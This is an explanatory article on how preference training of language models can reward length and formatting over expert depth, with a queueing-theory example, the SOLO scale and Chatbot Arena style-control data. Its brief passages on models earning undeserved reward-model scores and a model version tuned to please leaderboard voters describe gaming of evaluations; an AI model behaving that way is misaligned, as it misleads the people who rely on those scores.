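# Generic and expert-level answers from language models: why a well-organised list can lack depth

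## How are language models trained to give answers people prefer?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are preference-tuned language models, which means their developers have trained them further to give answers that people tend to choose over the alternatives. These models follow instructions closely, but they have a habit of answering open questions, which have no single right answer, with generic lists. Someone who asks how a small town should prepare for floods will often get a tidy list with bold headings about improving the drainage, raising public awareness, planning evacuation routes and working with the regional authorities. Every point is true, but the same list would suit almost any town on a river and contains nothing a flood engineer wouldn't already know.

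A reply of this kind is a generic answer because its points are common knowledge and would fit many other questions. An expert-level answer selects, ranks, explains and connects its points for the case at hand, as a competent specialist would. Either kind can be short or long, and can be written as flowing prose or formatted with lists, headings and bold text. Yet format and depth get mixed up in training, because developers teach a model what people like by turning people's choices into a number, and those choices don't include the reasons behind them.

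### Learning from text and from example answers

Training starts with pretraining. Developers split a vast body of documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "learn" and "-ing", and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, mostly from the internet, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model continues a text the way such texts usually continue, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

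A base model is trained on text by specialists and by everyone else. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a false belief that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to be aware of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Programming is similar, since good code may be rare in the training text while common mistakes are plentiful. On this view, much of the later training selects from what the model can already produce.

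The selection begins with fine-tuning on example answers. People write good replies to sample prompts (what a user types), and developers train the base model on those replies, still by next-token prediction. The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their answers to some 13,000 prompts. But good answers take time to write, and an example alone doesn't show which other answers would have been worse. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one.

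### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question and a label showing which one a rater chose. A rater is a person who compares or scores answers. In a small example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer advises a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and includes a short draft to send. The rejected answer advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors "have to deal with it".

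For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the method gets a lot of data out of one sitting. By the contractors' own classification, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, against about 18% for classification and question answering. One prompt that the researchers wrote to show what users typically ask for reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". There is no answer key for that. (It also asks for a list, which is worth remembering before blaming every list on the training.)

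OpenAI selected the raters for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their skill at spotting harmful text, rather than for knowledge of any one field. The raters wrote some of the prompts themselves, but most came from OpenAI's customers, and for those the raters had to infer what the customer wanted. Two raters agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of these raters and of the researchers who instructed them, and they do not claim that it captures human values more broadly.

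### From choices to scores

Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to do it instead. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a layer that outputs this number in place of the layer that picks the next token.

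The raters never supplied any numbers, only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that answer A beats answer B when their scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose a reward model gives the polite email advice 1.5 and the curt advice 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that a rater chooses the polite answer. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied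 the method earlier to summaries of Reddit posts, describes the reward model's task equivalently, as predicting the log odds that raters judge a summary the better one.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each pair, the developers compute the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, and take the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If the rater chose the polite answer, the error is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chose the curt one, the error is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores move towards values whose predicted probabilities match how often raters chose each kind of answer.

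Reward models are far from perfect at predicting which answers people prefer. In the InstructGPT project, they predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and the choices of other raters about 70% of the time. The raters agreed with each other at close to the same rate, so a reward model trained on their choices could hardly do much better.

### Training the model to raise its score

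The language model now writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

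Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, normally the one fine-tuned on example answers. The first part is the expected reward, the average score of the answers the model now writes. The second part subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures that distance by averaging, over the answers the model now writes, the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become than it was at the start. It is zero if nothing has changed.

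β is the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues set out the exact solution, in which the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, an answer that scores one point above a rival becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to that rival than it was before. With β at 0.1, the same one-point lead is worth a factor of about 22,000. A high β therefore keeps the model close to where it started, and a low β lets modest differences in score decide almost everything.

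Developers penalise the language model for drifting far from its original behaviour because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. When the language model's output is very different from that text, its answers can get high scores they don't deserve. The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it the model could end up giving a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

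Preference training made language models far more useful, whatever its effect on the depth of their answers. The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the raters chose InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is one of several alternatives to this recipe. It trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The mathematics still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula and the same β, so the language model learns directly from whatever preferences the pairs contain.

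In best-of-n sampling, the developer has the language model write n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest (Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). This method does not change the language model.

A model judge is a language model that follows written instructions to compare or grade answers in place of a person. Developers use model judges to label preference pairs cheaply, to supply rewards during training, and to estimate how often a finished model's answers would beat another model's.

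### Checkable rewards and rubrics

By 2025, automatic checks had become an important source of reward alongside human preference. For a mathematics problem with a known result, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. For code, it can run tests. The reward is then 1 or 0 and needs no reward model. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, drove much of the progress in mathematical reasoning and programming. Lambert notes that developers who use it often drop the β penalty, since there is no learned score for the model to exploit. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and still used reward models for general requests.

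No program can check advice on flood defences in this way. Good answers vary too much to match against a key, and a town council cannot try each one out to see whether it works. Rubrics are an attempt to get closer to such a check. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by a specialist for a single question, that a judge uses to grade an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into rewards for questions in medicine and science. In one version, a model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one of each, an answer that misses only the important criterion earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

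*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination outperformed either method alone. Rubrics still require judgements of quality, because someone has to decide which criteria matter and how much, and a judge has to decide whether an answer that mentions drainage has explained it. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and then graded other answers against them. In the version that did best overall, the judge read the rubric and gave the whole answer one mark from 1 to 10, without a fixed formula for combining the criteria.

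### What the score picks up

The student's email shows why this dependence on judgement matters for format. The chosen answer is polite, has 40 words against the other's 15, and includes a draft ready to send. From this one pair, a reward model could attach a higher score to courtesy, length or ready-made drafts, because each predicts the rater's choice equally well. More pairs narrow this down only if some answers have one of these features without the others. If careful answers in the data also tend to be long, length will help to predict the choice even when no rater cared about it.

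A reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty and many other features of an answer into a single score, as *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book explains. Surface features easily affect this score. Gunjal and colleagues list length and formatting among the superficial traits that reward models tend to rely on, and in *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert calls length "the most-rewarded surface feature".

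Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers to the flood question. The two answers in each pair make the same points, one as a list and the other as prose, and raters choose the list 60 times in 100, perhaps because it is quicker to read. The score difference that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. A reward model trained on them will tend to score other lists higher by about that much, even a list with nothing useful to a flood engineer. The model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the raters meant to reward it.

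## What does an expert answer contain that a generic list lacks?

On 28 February 2025 the writer Laura Preston asked ChatGPT for the day's most important headlines in the United States. The reply, which Preston describes in Columbia Journalism Review's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025), was 441 words long, with ten bullet points under five headings. Each point had a bold phrase as a headline, then a sentence or two and a link. That day's meeting between Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared under "Politics and Government", although another heading was "International Relations". The meeting had turned into a row in front of the cameras, but it got the same treatment as the appointment of a Russian ambassador. The last heading, "Economic and Social Updates", covered two stories with little in common.

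Preston later asked ChatGPT for an overview of a statement by Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union. It returned three bulleted "key excerpts" that together made up the entire statement, which was three sentences and 87 words long. The bullets looked like a selection, although the model had left nothing out.

GPT-4o, the model that wrote the digest, is now old, but complaints about the habit continued after it. In *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Sam objected to bullet points in letters, and another user reported the same problem with emails from ChatGPT 5.2. A few complaints aren't enough to tell how common the habit is in newer models, or what a better answer would have contained. The second is easier to see with a request for advice.

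### A slow web service

Suppose a small company that takes bookings online asks: "Our web service is slow at peak hours. What should we do?" A generic list might be:

- Add caching
- Optimise your database queries
- Add more servers
- Monitor performance

(Caching means keeping copies of results that many users ask for, so that the service doesn't have to work them out again.) All four suggestions are sensible. An engineer who specialises in performance might reply like this instead:

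> Do all requests slow down at peak, or only the slowest few? If it's only a few, I'd look for what they have in common, and the rest of this doesn't apply. If ordinary requests slow down too, I'd suspect a queue, probably at the database, so I'd check how busy it gets. At 90%, the average request takes ten times as long as on an idle machine, and at 80% it takes five times as long. If the database is at 90%, moving a ninth of the peak load to another hour should therefore halve the average. Scheduled reports are often the easiest to move. I'd try that before paying for another server. If the average barely changes, the queue is somewhere else.

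The engineer's figures come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The simplest case is a single server that handles one request at a time. Let S be the service time, meaning the average time one request takes when nothing is ahead of it, and let ρ be the share of the server's capacity in use. A new request waits for the requests ahead of it and then takes S itself. If there are L requests ahead on average, the mean response time T is S + LS. By a general rule known as Little's law, L equals the arrival rate multiplied by T, because the longer each request stays, the more of them are present at once. The arrival rate multiplied by S is ρ, the share of the time that the server is busy. So LS equals ρT, which gives T = S + ρT, and therefore

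$$T = \frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

Third Bit's *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) derives the same result in other symbols and contrasts it with a common assumption among managers, that "90% busy is only a little worse than 80% busy". If S is 50 milliseconds, the mean response time is 250 milliseconds at 80%, 500 at 90% and 1,000 at 95%. Going from 90% to 80% removes 10 of the 90 points of load, which is the engineer's one-ninth reduction.

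### What the engineer added

The most obvious difference is selection. Dozens of things can slow down a web service, but the engineer named one suspected cause. According to a McKinsey Quarterly article on business strategy, this kind of selection is the core of a good plan. Good leaders find the "one or two critical issues" in a situation and concentrate their resources there. The article uses Nelson's victory at Trafalgar as its example.

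The engineer's opening question is meant to provide a reason for the selection, which would otherwise be a guess. In the single-server model at 90% use, half of all requests take longer than about 7S, so a queue slows typical requests as well as the slowest ones. If the typical request is as fast at peak as at midnight, a queue for the whole database can't be the explanation. *Thinking Clearly About Performance, Part 1*, in Communications of the ACM, also covers percentiles (such as how slow the slowest few per cent of requests are) and diagnosing problems near its beginning.

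The engineer also put the remedies in a deliberate order, whereas the items in the generic list could be rearranged without changing the advice. Moving a ninth of the load comes first because it costs almost nothing and tests the diagnosis before anyone spends money. It is also the remedy that improves speed the least, cutting the mean response time from 10S to 5S. A second identical server sharing the queue with the first would cut it to about 1.25S, and making queries run twice as fast would cut it to about 0.9S.

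The mechanism that explains the ranking also connects all four items on the generic list. Caching lowers ρ by reducing the number of requests that reach the database, and another server lowers it by sharing them. Faster queries lower S, and they also lower ρ because the database finishes each job sooner, which is why doubling the speed cuts the average response time by a factor of eleven. The time spent waiting falls even further. In *On queuing theory*, an online discussion among programmers, Martin Thompson, replying to Michaël (2019), put the reduction in average waiting at about 20-fold for a system that starts at 90% use. Monitoring, the fourth item, is how the company would measure ρ.

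Once the connection is clear, a reader can see that the remedies partly replace one another, which nobody could learn from the list. After one of them has brought the database down to 45% use, there is little waiting left for the others to remove, so a company that did all four would probably waste money.

Advice like this holds only under certain conditions. The formula assumes one server, requests that arrive at random, and service times that vary in a particular random way. MeasureIT's *Mind Your Knees and Queues* (2023) warns that people who know these curves well tend to forget the assumptions behind them. Some assumptions matter more than others. With two servers and one shared queue, cutting use from 90% to 80% still nearly halves the mean response time, from about 5.3S to 2.8S, but if requests arrive in bursts, waits will be longer than the formula predicts. The engineer reasonably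 left all this out and stated only the condition that would change what the company should do. If only a few requests are slow, the rest of the advice doesn't apply.

Finally, the engineer made a prediction that could be wrong. The company can move its reports tomorrow and see whether the average halves. No measurement could count against "Optimise your database queries", so the generic list is safer for whoever gives it. A specific diagnosis can send people in the wrong direction, which is a real disadvantage of expert answers. It helps that the engineer said what failure would look like and what it would mean.

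Most of this depends on knowing a curve that few people use. According to ACM Queue's *You Don't Know Jack about Application Performance*, only capacity planners and performance engineers always work with it.

### The same content in the other format

So far the generic answer has been a list and the expert answer has been prose, which makes it tempting to blame the bullets. Swapping the formats shows why that would be a mistake. Here is the engineer's advice as a list:

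1. Compare the median response time at peak with the median at a quiet hour. If they are about the same, only a few requests are slow. Find out what those have in common and skip the other steps.
2. If the median has risen, measure how busy the database is. Near 90%, requests spend most of their time waiting.
3. Move a ninth of the peak load to another hour, starting with scheduled reports. This should bring the database down to 80% and halve the average response time.
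4. If it does, and you need more, consider another server. If it doesn't, look for the queue elsewhere.

And here is the generic list as prose:

> Slow performance at peak hours is a common challenge, and the best results come from a balanced approach. Caching can take pressure off your database, while well-optimised queries make every request more efficient. As demand grows, additional servers provide the capacity you need, and regular monitoring helps you to stay ahead of problems before they affect your users.

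The numbered version keeps nearly everything of value, and its steps may even be easier to follow. The prose version adds verbs, connecting words and a confident tone, but the company still doesn't know what to do first. Business writers wrote this kind of prose long before chatbots. Fortune's *For 2013 think a bit more say a lot less* (2013) quotes a sentence from a company that wanted to "instill a differentiated skill-set", among several other aims, and calls such sentences "gussied-up laundry lists".

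All four combinations of format and content are therefore possible, so a reader can't tell from the format alone which kind of content to expect. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) makes a similar distinction between generic and expert versions of the same answer. Its expert prompt asks for precise guidance "tailored to the specific situation".

### A scale for structure

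Teachers have long had to grade answers that mention all the right things without connecting them. In 1982 the education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis published a scale for doing this, the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome). *Going SOLO* (2011), a post on the teacher's blog Learning Spy, quotes Biggs as wanting to judge students' work by its quality instead of by how many bits they got right. The definitions below follow Biggs's *Enhancing teaching through constructive alignment* (1996), and the examples apply them to the slow web service.

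| Level | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Misses the point | "The website needs a more modern design." |
| Unistructural | Picks up one aspect, or a few | "Add a server." |
| Multistructural | Covers several aspects but treats them separately | "Add caching, optimise queries, add servers and monitor performance." |
| Relational | Integrates the parts into a coherent whole | "Caching, faster queries and extra servers all make the database less busy, so start with the cheapest and measure again." |
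| Extended abstract | Generalises the whole to new situations | "Anything people queue for slows down sharply near full capacity, so we should set a limit for the payment system and the phone lines too." |

The most important step here is from multistructural to relational. An answer can reach the multistructural level by including more points, but to become relational it has to connect those points to each other. The typical generic list is multistructural, and adding more suggestions won't make it relational.

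Some teachers require students to explain how things are related, not just describe them, in order to pass. Svensäter and Rohlin (2022), in *Assessment model blending formative and summative assessments using the SOLO taxonomy*, describe a written examination for final-year dental students at Malmö University, with five realistic scenarios and four open questions on each. To pass a scenario, a student had to give a relational answer to at least one question and an incorrect answer to no more than one. A student who gave four correct descriptions but didn't explain how things were related failed the scenario. The students mostly found the feedback useful, but suggested that the descriptive level might be good enough. Their objection is reasonable, because a correct description is enough for some questions.

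Graders usually agree on these levels to within one level. Hattie and Brown review the evidence in a 2004 technical report for asTTle, a school assessment project in New Zealand. When Biggs and Collis had two judges classify answers to history questions, the judges chose the same level 79% of the time and were one level apart another 11% of the time. In another test, 30 teachers sorted exam questions by level. They chose the correct level 60% of the time and were within one level of it 96% of the time. The levels also correlate somewhat with other measures of achievement. A study by Pandey and Zimitat, summarised in *Reflecting on gamified learning in medical education*, found a correlation of 0.61 between the SOLO ratings of 97 first-year medical students in anatomy and their final grades. The correlation with the students' own reports of how deeply they studied was much weaker, at 0.24.

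These results concern students, whose answers are evidence of what they understand. The scale can describe a language model's answer, but it doesn't show what the model could have written. Researchers have also begun to automate the grading. In *ToST*, Ling and Yu (2026) had GPT-5 assign SOLO levels to students' reasoning in mathematics.

A more serious limitation is that SOLO grades an answer's structure, not its truth. Hattie and Brown's sample relational answer to why it gets dark at night is that the sun goes around the earth, with 12 hours of day and 12 of night. This connects the parts into a whole, but it is wrong. Similarly, an engineer could give an excellent account of queueing that didn't help a company whose real problem was a single faulty page. An expert-level answer has to be relational, correct and about the case at hand, but SOLO tests only whether it is relational.

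### Hard cases

Technical vocabulary is the easiest way to make a generic answer look expert. Suppose the company gets this advice: "Deploy a distributed in-memory cache, refactor your query execution plans, implement horizontal autoscaling and establish full-stack observability." This means add caching, optimise queries, add servers and monitor performance. Translating the terms into plain words is a good test, because it reduces this advice to the original list but leaves the substance of the engineer's answer intact. Biggs's grading scheme for a psychology course put "some effort in the acquisition of terminology" in the barely satisfactory category.

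Jargon can also make an answer harder to read, and it is easy to mistake that difficulty for depth. Hattie and Brown distinguish difficulty from depth, and they illustrate the levels of depth with a row of matchstick houses in which neighbouring houses share a wall. One house takes 5 sticks, two take 9 and three take 13. Counting the sticks in a very long row is tedious and easy to get wrong, but it is still only counting. A child who is told that 52 houses take 209 sticks and works out that 53 take 213 is doing easy arithmetic but thinking more deeply, because the child has noticed that each new house needs four more sticks.

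A surgical checklist is harder to classify as generic or expert. The team uses it to confirm the patient's identity, mark the site of the operation and count the sponges. The items are short, unexplained and mostly unconnected, and the same list suits thousands of operations. It is multistructural at best on the SOLO scale, and it looks generic by the definition used so far. But writing it took expertise, because someone had to know which few steps skilled people forget under pressure and when a reminder would still help. The checklist leaves out the reasons because its readers already know them. They use it to check that every step has been done, and connections between the items would get in the way. A list of things that can cause bleeding, however, would be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know why a particular patient was still bleeding. Whether an answer is deep enough depends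 on what the reader asked and already knows.

Very short answers raise a similar problem. An engineer who knows the company well might say, "Move the scheduled reports out of the peak hour." This could be the most useful sentence in the discussion, but it doesn't show how the engineer selected and ranked the options, so a reader who doesn't know the engineer can't tell the advice from a lucky guess. Twenty more words would fix that: "The database is 90% busy and they make up a ninth of its load, so average response time should halve." The two sentences are shorter than the generic prose above, and they contain a mechanism, two measurements and a prediction.

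At the other extreme, a long essay can be shallow. It might have a section on each of the four suggestions, with some history, the main benefits and the usual challenges. It might also use connecting words without connecting any ideas, as in "caching is important because it improves performance", which only repeats itself. Another essay could explain correctly and in detail how caches work, how databases plan their queries and how servers share traffic, and still not help the company choose. That essay would be closer to a textbook than to a generic answer. It would explain each point in depth but not how the points relate to each other or to this particular service, so judging it by the number of explanations would overrate it.

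### What bullet points leave out

Many lists are shallow even though a list can be deep, and the best-known argument about why comes from business planning. *Strategic Stories*, which Shaw, Brown and Bromiley published in *Harvard Business Review* in 1998, draws on Gordon Shaw's years of reviewing plans at the manufacturer 3M. Shaw had read hundreds of plans, nearly all in bullet points, and thought most were lists of "good things to do".

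One business unit proposed to reduce its costs, speed up the development of new products and "increase responsiveness", a plan that would suit any company at any time. According to the article, the managers who wrote it weren't incompetent and could probably have supplied the details if someone had asked. "Increase responsiveness" might have meant delivering on time in an industry where everybody else was late, which could be an excellent strategy, but readers couldn't tell that from the plan.

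The article's more interesting criticism is that a list shows little about how its items relate. A list can show that items come in a certain order, that some matter more than others, or that they belong together, but only one of these at a time. Another plan had three objectives: to increase market share by 25%, to increase profits by 30%, and to introduce ten new products a year. Perhaps a larger market share would bring in the profits to pay for new products. Perhaps new products would raise both share and profits. Or the company might have a windfall to spend on advertising and development to gain market share. The same bullet points describe all three strategies, even though each would fail for different reasons.

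Shaw and colleagues think the list format contributes to the problem because it lets writers skip deciding how their points fit together. Writing full sentences makes them decide. As an alternative, they print a plan for 3M's vehicle graphics division as a story. The division's patents are expiring and three rivals are competing on price. 3M can't win a price war because its overheads are high, so it needs a technological lead. A digital store of customers' images would cut delivery times from as much as four weeks to as little as three hours.

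The plan is much better than the three bullet points that the article sets beside it. But it is far longer and contains facts that the bullets don't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prose from the effect of the extra content. The remark about lists is also true only of their layout, since a single item can contain the word "because", just as the engineer's numbered steps contained "if". The article also warns that a story won't help if it is only a series of bullets joined by "and then".

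The designer and statistician Edward Tufte took up their argument after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, he examined a slide that Boeing engineers had prepared for NASA while the shuttle was in orbit, to assess whether debris had damaged its wing. The slide had a reassuring title, "Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", above 11 short sentences on six levels of hierarchy. According to the last sentence, the debris was far bigger than anything in the tests, and Tufte calculated that it was 640 times as large. Anyone who had connected this decisive fact to the title would have had to rewrite the title.

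The board that investigated the accident agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. This is strong evidence that important connections can get lost in a list, but weaker evidence that the list was to blame, because Tufte also found failures in the engineering analysis. *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, a later discussion on Tufte's website, criticises bullet points that show "effects without causes, actions without actors", and raises the question of whether such slides merely hide good engineering or reveal deeper failures. The examples can't settle that question, because a list is convenient for a writer who hasn't worked out the connections but can also leave out connections the writer has worked out.

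### What lists are good for

Advice on business memos from Darden, the business school of the University of Virginia, recommends bold headings and bullet points so that a busy reader can get the gist by scanning the page. It also recommends including "facts unique to this situation" and warns against a "laundry list" of everything that could go wrong. Its author evidently thought a memo could be easy to scan and still be specific to the case.

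Lists also suit procedures. Someone restarting a booking service needs numbered steps rather than a paragraph. A missing item is also easier to notice in a list than in a page of prose. Shaw and colleagues add that bullet points are concise, and that people can move and change them during a meeting. Even Tufte grants that a bullet list can help a very disorganised speaker get organised.

Tufte's advice to NASA shows how much a structured format can hold. A group there had estimated the risks of shuttle flights and presented them on slides, which Tufte thought spoiled good technical work. He told them to put the risks in order in one large table, with a column of comments giving the background to each estimate.

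## Do human raters reward format over substance?

People choose longer and more heavily formatted answers more often than chance would predict, although formatting alone explains little of this preference. Raters who cared only about depth would have no reason to favour lists or prose, since either can be deep or shallow. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models.

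*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined the answers in 49,865 of these comparisons. The chosen answers averaged 192 words, about 20% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the chosen answers and 15.8% of the rejected ones. Lists and bold text were also more common in the chosen answers.

These votes are dated, since they concern models from 2023 and early 2024. The counts also have a more basic weakness. If the better models also happened to write longer answers with more lists, the winning answers would be longer and contain more lists even if no voter cared about either.

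### Separating the style from the model

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to separate the effect of format from that of substance. *Does style matter?* describes its method, called style control, which starts from the site's usual ranking. That ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do, but gives each language model a single strength instead of scoring each answer separately.

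Style control adds four features of the answers to this formula: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases. For each vote, LMSYS took the difference between the two answers on each feature and divided it by their total:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the four features comparable, and fitted this formula to the votes:

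$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a model's strength, each $z$ is one of the rescaled differences, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The fitting procedure finds the strengths and weights that together best predict the votes. If a model wins mainly when its answer is much longer than its rival's, the procedure attributes some of those wins to length, which lowers the model's estimated strength.

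LMSYS fitted the formula with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after this kind of rescaling, an answer that is one unit ahead in length wins about 56% of votes against an equally strong model, while an answer that is one unit ahead in lists wins 50.8%. When length is left out, the weight on lists more than triples, because long answers usually contain more lists and the weight then includes some of the effect of length. Most of the apparent preference for lists in these votes is therefore a preference for length, or for something that comes with it.

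The formula's measure of lists is crude, though, because it records the largest possible difference whenever one answer has a list and the other has none, whether the list has two items or twenty. If voters like short lists and dislike long ones, a single weight would average the two reactions and could be close to zero.

Small weights can still change a model's rank by many places when many models have similar scores. The table shows the overall ranks of some models, with ties where the votes didn't clearly favour one model.

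| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was reputed to be much stronger. Style control ranked them below it. On a subset of harder prompts, it moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a shared 1st. The leader stayed first in every version of the ranking, so its top rank didn't depend on these four features.

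### Tone, and more recent votes

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at the site, extended the method to tone and the number of emojis. A Gemini model classified the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The weight on length was 0.238, almost the same as before, and the weight on lists was 0.020. Very positive replies had a small advantage (0.029), negative ones had a slightly larger disadvantage (−0.043), and emojis made almost no difference.

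Without adjustment for model strength, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them ("Roast me") and prefer the one that does it properly. In those cases the tone is part of what the user asked for, so it is hard to count it as only style.

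With the extended controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had tuned that version of Llama to appeal to human voters. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer.

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley–Terry ranking. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published data lacked a recent Gemini model, someone from Arena added the model by hand.

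Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other corrections the site has made since. In August 2025 the staff went back to the ordinary formula as the default for ranking search tools, because style affected those votes differently. In September 2025 they began removing votes from people who seemed to be voting arbitrarily. In May 2026 they corrected for a bias towards the answer on the left, which they had found in votes collected during ordinary chats. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so at least some votes depend on something other than content. Since June 2026 a separate ranking for AI agents has also counted what users do, such as downloading a file or trying again.

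Votes collected by another company, Scale AI, on models from 2025 show similar preferences. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers, one from the model they are already using. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th in the ranking and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th.

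89% of Scale AI's users had a college degree, so lack of education doesn't explain these choices. But most of their prompts needed no more than school or undergraduate knowledge, and on such questions an expert may have little to add to a generic answer. The votes therefore rarely show whether people recognise depth.

### Errors that raters overlook

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji tested more directly what raters care about by giving them deliberately flawed answers. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too brief or had grammatical mistakes.

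How damning this is depends on how bad each fault was. One wrong date in a full and useful answer may well matter less to a reader than an answer too short to help. However, anyone can see that an answer is short or ungrammatical, while a reader who doesn't already know a fact can't see that the answer got it wrong.

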